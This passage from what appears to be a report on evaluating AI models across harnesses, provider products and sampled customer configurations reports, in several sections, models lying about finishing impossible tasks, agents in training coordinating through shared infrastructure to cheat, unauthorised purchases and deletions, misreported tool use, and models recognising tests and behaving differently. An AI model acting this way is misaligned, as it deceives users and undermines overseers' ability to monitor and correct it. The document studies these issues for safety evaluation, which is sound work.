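The argument fails completely when harm does not rise with capability. For example, an agent might sort a company's mailbox under an instruction never to delete legal correspondence. In a simple harness that drops the oldest text from the model's context, the instruction eventually disappears and the agent deletes the letters. With a better harness that keeps the instruction, the agent does not delete them. The strongest setup is the safer one here, so a provider that tested only that setup would miss the accident.

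The best-performing integration is often not the one that reveals a model's worst propensities. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a programming task that was impossible to complete. The model lied about having completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. The harm came from what the model did when it failed, and weak integrations fail more often than strong ones. In Gringras's experiments, adding a critic made one model's answers less safe and another's safer, so a provider can't assume that a more elaborate setup changes behavior in a consistent direction.

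For its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured capabilities at maximum reasoning effort, but it measured safety on matters such as disallowed content and mental health at the lowest settings in use, because most people use those. Low settings suit tests for harms that add up over ordinary conversations, but they cover only one end of the range, and the model may behave worst somewhere in the middle.

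Harm can also depend on what an integration is connected to. According to a timeline CSIS describes of the events before the Hugging Face break-in, models in training that faced accidentally impossible tasks had used shared infrastructure as a channel to coordinate ways of cheating. OpenAI patched the weaknesses and resumed training, but agents recreated the channel within days. A single agent tested in a sealed environment has no such channel, however strong its harness or large its budget. A deployer who lets a modest agent exchange messages with a hundred others may therefore create a risk that tests of the strongest single agent did not reveal.

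## Testing through the provider's own products

A provider can avoid guessing at other people's setups by running its evaluation tasks in its own coding agent or chat application, with the same prompts, tools, permission rules and filters that its users get. For example, OpenAI would test a new model in Codex or ChatGPT, and Anthropic would test one in Claude Code.

Testing a model through the provider's own products doesn't require building anything, and the result describes a system that many people use, unlike a score from an agent scaffold such as ReAct or Triframe. The provider also knows every setting and keeps logs, so it can compare the model's behavior in testing with its behavior after release.

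Logs also make larger tests possible. For the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI used 54,218 tasks that its employees had given Codex. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each write a new one in the production Codex harness. Another model simulated the results of tool calls, and a monitor flagged misconduct. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra's rate is about one flag per 1,600 tasks, so a 100-task benchmark would most likely have produced no flags for either model.

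The replay was imperfect. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the real run from a pair, the model chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time. A model that couldn't tell them apart would do so 50% of the time. OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about risk inside the company, because outside customers' tasks differ.

### Codex as a floor

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks outside evaluators for a Codex baseline, which it calls a "common floor", so that they don't test its models only through a stripped-down interface.

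The Codex baseline is a floor on a model's capability. If a model solves 55% of a set of tasks in Codex, its best achievable score is at least about 55%, and a better harness may produce a higher one. OpenAI gives evaluators separate guidance on drawing out a model's strongest performance, so it does not present the Codex baseline as a substitute for that work.

If the floor on a model's capabilities is above the danger threshold, the developer can conclude that the model is dangerous without testing it in a stronger harness. In the tests that helped OpenAI classify Astra as Critical, the model worked in the standard Codex harness with web access, a very high reasoning setting and up to 64 subagents. Experts supervised but were not allowed to contribute ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a browser build that lacked some production protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted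 the attack to the official release.

The same logic does not apply to a model's behavior. If a model deletes files without permission in 1% of Codex runs, the rate in other harnesses could be higher or lower, and Codex has protections that many of them lack.

OpenAI also suggests the open-source version of Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. This suggestion is harder to defend, because Codex is native to only one company's models. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, did much worse on the PolyWorkBench office tasks in Codex than in Claude Code.

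Providers also change their products. OpenAI updated the Codex harness when it released Astra, so comparing Astra in the new Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol in the old one would mix the effects of the new model and the new harness. As with METR's suite, the evaluator has to run the older model again in the new harness.

### Whether the native harness is the strongest

A company can develop its model and harness together, so its own harness might get the most out of the model. Li and colleagues could check this because their study included Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra. The table gives mean scores out of 100, and the last column is the average for the four general harnesses that ran the same model.

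| Native harness and benchmark | Native | Best of the four others | Average of the four others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, everyday terminal tasks | 68.9 | 65.4 (openJiuwen) | 61.9 |
| Claude Code, professional workflows | 54.3 | 53.1 (OpenHands) | 49.5 |
| Claude Code, Terminal-Bench 4 | 49.2 | 57.1 (OpenHands) | 40.9 |
| Codex, everyday terminal tasks | 63.7 | 66.4 (openJiuwen) | 64.3 |
| Codex, professional workflows | 56.3 | 58.5 (PI) | 54.5 |
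| Codex, Terminal-Bench 4 | 55.6 | 60.3 (PI) | 54.0 |

Claude Code led on two benchmarks but trailed OpenHands by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench 4. Codex was never the best harness for GPT-6 Astra, and it came fourth of five on everyday tasks. So a provider's own product is not always the best harness for its model.

The individual gaps are less certain. On Terminal-Bench 4, OpenHands beat Claude Code by five tasks and PI beat Codex by three, but two runs of the same configuration could easily differ by about three tasks. The "best of the four" column also favours the alternatives, because the highest of four noisy scores is usually somewhat inflated by chance.

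The averages are a fairer guide for a provider that has to pick one harness without knowing which is best. Claude Code beat the average of the other harnesses by about 5 to 8 points on every benchmark, and Codex stayed within 2 points of that average, so neither was ever a bad choice. But if Anthropic tested only with Claude Code on Terminal-Bench 4, its score would be 8 points below the best observed result and about 8 points above the average for the other harnesses.

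Li and colleagues cite a training result that points to the same conclusion. Further training raised one model's score by 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the model's own harness, and by 22.6 points in Codex. One possible reason is that the model already suited its native harness and had much more to learn about an unfamiliar one. If so, a provider that tests only in its own product is testing the model in the harness that suits it best.

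### What system cards report

System cards are the reports that providers publish alongside new models. The one for Astra describes tests in several different setups:

| What OpenAI tested | Setup |
|---|---|
| Responses to harmful requests | model without system-level safeguards |
| Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get past refusals) | model without production safeguards |
| Respect for blocks and warnings | model without system-level safeguards |
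| Honesty about its own work | model without the developer prompt that OpenAI's own products include |
| Care with purchases, messages and data | with and without the products' default confirmation policy |
| Responses to users under 18 | teen protections on |
| Misconduct in employees' coding tasks | production Codex harness and prompt |
| Attacks on real browsers and operating systems | standard Codex harness |

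Most of the safety tests therefore measure the model underneath the product. OpenAI says it wants the model's own behaviour to meet its standard before other protections are applied. A test of the model alone is usually harder to pass than a test of the product, and it is more relevant to customers who write their own prompts.

Product tests of a dangerous skill can give very different results from tests without safeguards. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that shows a security flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for verified security defenders, it completed 92%. A capability test in the default product would have measured the safeguards rather than the model's skill, so the hacking results in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) come from Daybreak Blue access.

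Anthropic turned this distinction into two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has those safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic reports that the next version, Mythos 5.1, substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all of Anthropic's hacking tests. Mythos is the right configuration to test for a claim about capability, but most customers cannot buy it.

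The safeguards change between releases. Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 5 has the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that Opus 5 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code. A refusal rate measured in one Claude product may therefore not hold for the next.

### What changes outside the product

Many downstream deployers never open the provider's application. Their software sends text to the model and receives its replies through an *application programming interface* (API). Much of what surrounds the model in Codex is then missing, or different:

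| | In Codex | In a customer's own system, through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | OpenAI's prompt, with rules against misleading the user | whatever the customer writes |
| Permissions | a sandbox, plus a second model that can review commands outside it | whatever the customer builds, perhaps nothing |
| Filters | misuse filters, plus a monitor that can pause unauthorised actions | misuse filters, plus a monitor whose powers depend on the type of request |
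| Tools | OpenAI's own and any that the user connects | anything, including payment systems |
| Human approval | a user who can answer questions | often nobody |
| Budget | the product's limits | as much as the customer will pay for |

The contents list of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) puts the agent sandbox and network access under product-specific protections and training against cyber misuse under model-specific ones. A customer who uses the model outside Codex keeps only the model-specific protections.

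The monitor for unauthorised actions works differently across OpenAI's products. According to OpenAI, if the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops. Some API requests have no lasting conversation identifier, and for these the monitor can send an alert but cannot pause anything. OpenAI does not apply the monitor to Astra in its Chat Completions API, because the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there.

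Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 also worked differently in Claude Code and the API. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code automatically passed flagged prompts to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 to answer. The API refused the same prompts unless the customer had switched on a similar fallback. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93% with Opus 4.8 answering the flagged questions and 56% with every refusal counted as a failure.

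The Codex harness is open source, so a customer can also run it through the API. Li and colleagues did something similar, accessing every model through a common endpoint. Their comparison is therefore evidence about the native harnesses, not about the products as a whole.

### A purchasing agent

Suppose a company uses GPT-5.6 Sol, through the API, to order spare parts overnight. OpenAI trains its models to follow a *confirmation policy*, a set of instructions on when to ask for the user's approval, such as before a purchase. OpenAI's own products include this policy by default. The company writes its own prompt and leaves the policy out because nobody is awake to approve the orders.

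OpenAI ran its models through realistic workplace applications with and without the policy, and counted the runs that ended in harm the user had not asked for:

| Model | Unauthorised transactions, with policy | Without policy | All unintended outcomes, with policy | Without policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.4% | 38.0% | 8.0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.3% | 33.5% | 7.2% | 19.7% |
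| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 6.8% | 3.0% | 3.4% |

Testing only the product would have given GPT-5.6 Sol an unauthorised transaction rate of 7.4%, but the company's agent resembles the version without the policy, which scored 38%. OpenAI filled these tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar options, so neither figure shows how often this happens in everyday use. Still, the agent made about five times as many unauthorised transactions without the policy.

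The same test can understate what the agent is able to do. If 30 of 100 purchasing tasks reach a point where the policy requires approval, and the test has no user to give it, those tasks remain unfinished and the product can't score above 70%. The company's agent has no instructions to stop and ask, so it may finish many of them. The provider would then conclude that the model is both less capable and safer than it is in the company's system. Adding a simulated user who approves purchases would correct the capability score but not the safety score.

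The policy makes much less difference for Astra, probably because Astra's training already makes it cautious. The policy made no difference to leaks of private data, where 4.3% of runs ended badly without it and 4.5% with it. So a provider can't assume that the gap it measures between product and API for one model will hold for later ones. Repeating the comparison for each model, by running the same tasks with one protection on and then off as OpenAI did here, only doubles the number of runs.

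### Testing what the provider already controls

A provider has reasons other than accuracy to prefer testing in its own products. They are the easiest to test, and their results are the easiest to improve. When a test in Codex goes badly, for example, OpenAI can rewrite the prompt or tighten the sandbox and run it again. This helps Codex users and improves the published score, but it doesn't help a customer with a different harness. A bad result in that customer's harness is much harder for OpenAI to fix, and so less welcome. A provider can favor its own products for these reasons without acting in bad faith.

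A provider's control over its own products does not guarantee that its tests cover everything, either. OpenAI noticed in internal testing that agents working for the same user in the same Codex harness sometimes communicate with one another, but it acknowledges that none of the measurements of communication between agents in its card capture this behaviour.

The argument for starting with a provider's own product is that, if well instrumented, it gives the cheapest credible baseline. People depend on the product, so the results matter to them. It can also be cheap to run. In Li and colleagues' study, the native harness was the least expensive of the five on Terminal-Bench 4 for both models, at about $12.40 a task for Claude and $4.60 for GPT, although Claude Code was the most expensive on professional workflows. Outsiders can buy the same product and repeat the test, which they can't do with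 a private research harness. However, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private reasoning tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days.

This is a good argument for including the product in a test plan, but it gives no reason to leave other systems out. It also depends on the product being well-instrumented. Claude Code recorded the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so evaluators who did not search the logs could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a pass rate of 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. To give an honest baseline, the provider has to report which model, prompt and filters produced each result.

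### Watching its own systems after release

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice commit to part of this method. Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires them to monitor their models after release. If they provide or deploy AI systems that integrate their own model, they must also monitor the model as part of those systems. For OpenAI this covers ChatGPT and Codex, and the word "deploy" suggests that it also covers agents that only employees use. Signatories use the results to judge whether the risks are still acceptable and whether to update the model report they send to the AI Office.

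This is the only kind of system singled out in Measure 3.5. The other methods in the measure, such as collecting user feedback, watching software repositories and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, are examples that signatories must take into account. A signatory that sells only API access and uses no such system itself has no duty under this clause, though it must still monitor its model in some appropriate way. The clause also applies only after release, so a provider could comply without running any tests in its product beforehand.

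As a result, providers will probably know most about the systems they protect best. Another part of Measure 3.5 works against this. Unless a model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed assessment, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to its most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safety mitigations. This access can reveal how the model behaves without the product's protections, but not which protections a bank or an online shop has put in place. To find that out, the provider needs data from its customers' systems.

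## Sampling the configurations customers actually use

A provider can learn about systems it did not build by testing a random sample of the configurations its customers run. It rebuilds each one in a test environment with the new model, runs its evaluations, and weights the results by the amount of use each configuration represents. This is the most direct way to estimate the usage-weighted average and the share of use above a danger threshold, but it is hard to do because the provider sees only part of each customer's system.

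### Choosing what to count

Before sampling, a provider has to decide whether to count accounts, requests (single calls to the model) or distinct configurations, and the choice changes the result. If it counts accounts, a company that resells the model through one account counts once, even if it serves a thousand businesses. Counting distinct configurations gives a hobbyist's abandoned experiment the same weight as a bank's help desk.

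Counting requests gives more weight to agents that work in many small steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls (requests by the model to use a tool) from the company's public API, and Anthropic acknowledges that the sample overrepresents long chains of calls. Suppose one agent makes 200 calls to fix a bug, another makes 2 calls to send a reminder, and each runs once a day. The first agent then accounts for 99% of their calls. Dividing each call's weight by the number of calls in its run would correct for this, but Anthropic cannot reliably tell which API requests belong to the same run.

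### Grouping and weighting

The provider then sorts the population into groups that probably differ in risk, by tools, autonomy and sector. Grouping lets it test a small, risky group far more often than that group's share of use would justify. Within each group it draws configurations at random, giving heavily used ones a proportionally higher chance. If W(g) is group *g*'s share of all use and r(g) is the share of its tested configurations that exceed the threshold, the share of all use above the threshold is roughly

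S ≈ Σ W(g) · r(g)

Here is an invented example with 300 tests:

| Group | Share of use | Tested | Above threshold | Contribution to S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents whose user approves actions | 70% | 100 | 2 | 1.4% |
| Support and office agents | 28% | 100 | 5 | 1.4% |
| Unattended agents with payment or security tools | 2% | 100 | 30 | 0.6% |

An estimated 3.4% of use involves dangerous configurations. Dividing the 37 dangerous configurations by 300 would give 12.3%, which is far too high because the provider tested the risky group out of proportion to its use. A proportional sample would have included only 6 tests of that group, too few to learn much about it.

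The provider can also weight by possible harm. If a failure in the last group does 50 times as much damage as a failure in the others, that group accounts for more than 90% of the expected harm but only 2% of the use. The factor of 50 is a judgment, so the provider should also report the unadjusted figure.

### What a provider can and cannot see

A provider that hosts its own model receives whatever the customer's harness sends it, including the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions), the tool definitions and the conversation so far. The provider can also infer how the customer uses the model from the pattern of calls. For example, an account that sends requests steadily through the night probably has nobody approving each step.

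Anthropic had Claude read each sampled call with this context and rate its risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and no other field made up more than a few percent. About 73% of calls seemed to have a person involved in some way. That figure is probably too high, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported a person where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, though that is about 8,000 calls in the sample.

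Anthropic can't see what happens after a call. If the model orders a trade, Anthropic doesn't know whether the customer's software carries it out or an employee checks it first. It also can't separate real use from other people's tests. In one of the riskiest groups of calls, the model was asked to build backdoors to steal access keys. Anthropic believes many of these calls were security evaluations, so a provider that sampled them would often be rebuilding someone else's test.

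The provider can't see some of the ways its models are used. A reseller's customers may all appear under the reseller's name, and if the provider publishes a model's weights, people who run the model on their own machines send the provider no data. For these users, the provider has to rely on public evidence such as Stein's census of agent tools, which doesn't cover which models call the tools or with what permissions.

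A provider sees much more in its own product. Anthropic could follow whole Claude Code sessions and analyzed about 500,000 of them. The median turn, from when Claude starts working until it stops, lasted around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. A random sample of 300 turns has about a one in four chance of including any turn from that top 0.1%, so a provider interested in long unattended work needs to sample long turns separately.

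The amount of autonomy users allow also changes while the software stays the same. New Claude Code users let it act without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Later work by Anthropic covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, up to April 2026, but it also describes only one product.

### Rebuilding a configuration

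Testers can easily copy a customer's system prompt and tool definitions, but using the customer's tools is harder, because letting an unreleased model operate a real payment system would risk the harm that the test should prevent. Testers usually have a second model simulate the tools' results instead, as OpenAI did when it replayed Codex tasks for Astra.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI on roughly 120,000 Codex runs by the company's own employees. They gave the simulating model four aids:

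- the original run, so that an identical call could receive an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

In the same real-or-simulated comparison that OpenAI ran on Astra's replayed tasks, the judging model picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids. When the simulator had all four aids, that figure rose to 49.5%, which is close to chance.

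A provider could take the original run and the database of a customer's agent from its own logs, if it has permission to use them, but the code, files and network services stay with the customer. Rebuilt runs of customer agents will therefore probably be less convincing than OpenAI's rebuilt Codex runs.

To measure capability in the rebuilt configuration, the provider gives the model the usual dangerous tasks with the customer's tools and limits. To measure propensity, it can replay the customer's ordinary work and count how often the model does something it should not.

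### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the provider draws 300 configurations at random, with equal chances, from a population of 100,000, and none exceeds the threshold. If a share *p* of the population is dangerous, the chance that all 300 tests come out clean is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest share that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

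With 300 clean tests, the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 1%, which still allows for 1,000 dangerous configurations among the 100,000. Lowering the bound to 100 configurations takes about 3,000 clean tests. At $294 for a pass of Terminal-Bench 4, 300 tests cost about $88,000 and 3,000 cost about $880,000.

The calculation assumes that every dangerous configuration in the sample fails its test. If the rebuilt versions are so crude that half of the dangerous ones pass, the bound doubles from 1% to 2%. If the provider draws configurations in proportion to use, the bound limits the share of use that involves dangerous configurations, so thousands of rarely used configurations could be dangerous without exceeding it. A covering array cannot provide such a bound because its runs are not a random sample of anything customers do.

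A second calculation estimates how much use the sample has not reached. Suppose the provider samples 300 requests, and 60 of them come from configurations that appear only once in the sample. Now imagine removing one request at random and asking whether its configuration still appears among the other 299. In 60 cases out of 300 it does not. The chance that the next request comes from a configuration the provider has never seen is therefore about

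60 / 300 = 20%

This is the *Good-Turing estimate*, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It matters when a provider looks up each customer's configuration in a catalogue of test results, because about a fifth of all use would have no entry. The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous that fifth is. If the provider tested all 300 and found none above the threshold, the 1% bound would still hold for use as a whole, but the entire 1% could lie in the unseen part, where it would amount to 5% of the unseen use.

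The estimate also depends on how the provider defines a configuration. If any change in a system prompt's wording creates a new configuration, almost every sampled request may have a unique one, and the estimate approaches 100%. If the provider distinguishes configurations only by their tools and level of autonomy, the estimate may fall to a few percent, but then one catalogue entry covers harnesses in which the same model could score very differently, as Claude Opus 5 did in OpenHands and PI. A provider that reports a low estimate should therefore also report how broadly it grouped configurations.

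### How well past traffic predicts a new model

Sampled traffic comes from the previous model, so forecasts based on it assume that customers will use the new one in much the same way. OpenAI tested this assumption on ChatGPT, using the method it announced in June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. Williams and colleagues took about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. As in the Codex replays, the new model wrote the next response, and another model graded it for misbehavior. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at what happened after release.

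When the true rate of a misbehavior changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts. The simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, though it was more accurate for 8 of the 11 whose rates changed substantially. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2.

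To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic through GPT-5.4. Neither the model nor the users had changed, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the test environment. The environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect copy of it, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

For chat, the difference between old and new traffic mattered less than the quality of the reconstruction. This is only moderately helpful to a provider that wants to sample its customers' agents, because agents are the hardest systems to reconstruct. The forecasts also covered successive versions of GPT-5, which people probably used in similar ways, and Williams and colleagues warn against relying on such forecasts when a model gains substantially new abilities or tools.

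### Uses that the sample misses

Random samples are bad at finding rare attackers. If one account in 10,000 belongs to a criminal, a sample of 300 accounts has about a 3% chance of including one. Even much larger samples can miss rare events. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million would catch only about 10% of the time. They suggest sampling risky traffic more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, as in the table above, but this works only if the provider can recognize the risky traffic.

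Sampling can miss malicious uses because attackers disguise them. Two of the high-risk or high-autonomy groups in Anthropic's data consisted of credential theft or backdoors "disguised as legitimate development", so a crude sort by sector would have put them with the ordinary coding agents. Anthropic's system also drops any group with too few customers, to protect their privacy, so a technique that only one criminal uses would not appear in the results. Searching for the strongest setup remains the better method for such harms.

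Past traffic also leaves out uses that do not exist yet. A model that can work reliably for a week will attract customers who had no reason to build a week-long agent before. Anthropic believes its models can already handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest Claude Code turns grew smoothly in length across model releases, which suggests that people's habits change even when the model does not.

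A provider can allow for some of this by changing the weights, without running new tests. In the example above, if unattended agents with payment or security tools grow from 2% to 6% of use, displacing coding agents, the share of use above the threshold rises from 3.4% to 4.5%. A recital in the EU Code's safety chapter, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, supports this kind of projection. In it, signatories recognise that they should take the extrapolation of current adoption rates into account when they identify systemic risks. However, a provider cannot reweight a group that is missing from the sample.

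European regulators seem to see the method as an addition to other tests. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office met the companies that signed the Code on 17 July 2026 and presented ways in which analysis of a model's use after release can support monitoring and contribute to risk assessment. Such information can "complement" evaluations before release, but CADE's account mentions no required sample size or design. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly lists deployment simulation alongside fixed evaluations, monitoring and adversarial auditing.

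### Privacy, contracts and consent

A system prompt may contain trade secrets, and tool results may contain other people's data. One of the riskier groups in Anthropic's sample retrieved patients' medical records. A hospital might agree to let the provider rebuild its agent, but the patients have not been asked. Contracts with business customers may also restrict how the provider uses their data.

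OpenAI's main forecasting study shows how much these limits can exclude. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out ChatGPT Enterprise, API traffic and Codex, where customers build or run their own agents. The study is good evidence that replaying past traffic can work, but it did not test the method on any downstream deployer's system.

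Anthropic instead had Claude read and classify the data, and gave staff only summaries of large groups, not the underlying records. The summaries are enough to estimate each group's share of use, but nobody can reconstruct a system prompt from one line. The provider could write its own stand-in based on the summary, such as an unattended purchasing agent for a retailer, with invented suppliers and orders. This protects the customer but leaves out the odd details that often cause trouble in real systems.

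Asking customers for permission biases the sample. Suppose customers who account for 40% of use agree to take part, and 2% of their use exceeds the threshold. That is 0.8% of all use. With no information about the other 60%, the true total could be anywhere from 0.8% to 60.8%. The extremes are implausible, but customers with something to hide are surely among the least likely to volunteer. Other customers may also have good reasons to refuse, much as the ARC Prize Foundation did not run its private tests on Fable 5 because of Anthropic's rule on keeping prompts.

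Customers could also run the tests themselves and send back only the scores. They have the real tools, so nobody would need to simulate those, and they would keep their data. In another recital, signatories to the Code recognise that cooperation with licensees and downstream providers may involve agreements to share risk-relevant information, with proportionate protection for sensitive material. The model provider would have to give selected customers the model before release and trust them to report bad results about their own products.

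Public data avoids the consent problem but produces less accurate forecasts. WildChat contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for agreeing to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations for each of three models. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. As OpenAI points out, people may not volunteer their more sensitive conversations, and the way AI is used has changed since then. There is also little reason to expect a chat collection to predict how agents behave.

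### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

Despite these problems, sampled configurations have an advantage for tests of propensity, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does with customers. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. On 2 December 2026, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026) that, in 96% of runs of one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

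Models do not always say when they recognize an evaluation. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites earlier AISI results in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. An evaluator who relied on the model's disclosures would have missed nearly all of these cases.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes an Anthropic measurement in which awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. The measurement does not show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small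 experiment, presented as tentative, on a task that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7% when the task included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models, acting as agents, responded to warnings and restrictions in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its score, but telling it what the evaluation was for did, and whether the score rose or fell depended on whether that description was correct.

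The two results may be compatible, because the line that changed Fable 5.2's behavior included what the benchmark measured as well as the fact that it was a test. If knowing the purpose is what matters, an artificial test can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on what the model thinks is being tested. A provider that doesn't know the direction of the error can't correct for it.

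Models find it much harder to recognize a test that replays real conversations. Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from an evaluation or real use. It classified 98.9 to 100% of runs from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.12% of replayed conversations and 5.38% of real ones. It seems to have recognized the traditional tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

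These results come from chats with GPT-5.2, an older model. An agent rebuilt with invented suppliers and a simulated payment system may contain clues that a newer model would notice. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models sabotage safety work as research assistants in a simulated AI company, and analyses whether they can tell evaluation from deployment. A provider can check for the same awareness in each rebuilt configuration. If a detector classifies 5% of a customer's real runs as tests and 60% of the rebuilt ones, the reconstruction needs more work before its propensity results are worth weighting.

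## Dividing a test budget among the methods and deciding when to retest

Test runs that a provider uses for one of the four methods aren't available for the others. The table compares what each method offers for its cost in estimating three quantities a provider might want to know: the ceiling, the usage-weighted average, and the share of use above the danger threshold.

| Method | What it estimates | Cost | What it misses | Who can check it |
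|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference agents | none of the three directly; differences between models, or the average effect of a harness feature | low: about $5,000 for 16 passes of a benchmark like Terminal-Bench 4 | the best combinations, features nobody listed, customers' systems | anyone who can buy access, if the code is public |
| Strongest setup within a budget | the ceiling, from below | high: mostly engineers' time, plus computing that rises with each gain | accidents in weak setups, misconduct that has little to do with skill | specialists with a version that doesn't refuse |
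| Provider's own product | a minimum for the ceiling, and one point in the average | low: the system already exists | systems without the product's protections | any customer, after release |
| Sampled customer configurations | the average and the share above the threshold | high: rebuilding tools, getting consent, and some 300 clean runs for a 1% bound | rare attackers, resellers' customers, uses that don't exist yet | the provider, customers for their own systems, a regulator with legal powers |

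### Which methods belong together

The search for the strongest setup and the customer sample are the most useful combination. The search covers the rare attacker whom a sample would miss, and if the strongest setup exceeds the danger threshold, the sample helps the provider decide whom to restrict.

Testing reference agents also works well as a first stage before the search. A pairwise array is unlikely to contain the best configuration, but it gives engineers a starting point. Without it, they tend to start from whichever harness they already know.

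Testing its own product also lets a provider check the method it uses to rebuild runs from the customer sample. There it has both the real logs and everything it needs to rebuild a run, so it can see how closely the rebuilt runs match the real ones. If rebuilt runs of Codex showed three times as much misconduct as the real ones, OpenAI would have little reason to trust its rebuilt versions of customers' agents.

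Reference agents plus the product is a pair to be wary of, because the provider chose or built all of that software itself. It would learn roughly how the new model compares with the last one, but very little about the ceiling or about a purchasing agent that runs overnight with no confirmation policy. A provider with a launch date will still be tempted by this pair, since it is the cheapest and outsiders can check both halves.

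### Forty runs for a cyber assessment

Suppose a provider has a budget of 40 runs to test whether its new model could attack company networks. In each run, one configuration attempts 100 hacking tasks once each. The provider has 200 tasks and splits them at random into a development half, for improving setups, and a held-out half, for final measurements. It decides beforehand to treat the model as dangerous if it solves at least 65% of the tasks. The scores here are invented.

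Liu and Han measured a 13% rate of flipped results on bug repair. At that rate, two runs of the same configuration would typically differ by about 3.6 points on 100 tasks, so a gap between two single runs means little unless it exceeds about 7 points.

The four product runs come first because they need the least work. The provider runs the new model and its predecessor in its coding agent, each once with the normal safeguards and once with the access it gives to verified security defenders. With that access, the new model solves 44% of the held-out tasks and its predecessor solves 33%. If the new model had reached 65%, the provider could have called it dangerous at once and spent the rest of the budget on attacking the safeguards.

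The next 16 runs are the pairwise array of five factors with four levels each, on the development tasks. The average score is 28%. Averaged over the four runs in which each option appears, giving the model all three tools adds 4 points to that, compaction adds 5 and the largest budget, 64 million tokens, adds 12. The control loop and the time limit on commands make no difference that stands out from chance. If the gains simply add up, the combination should score

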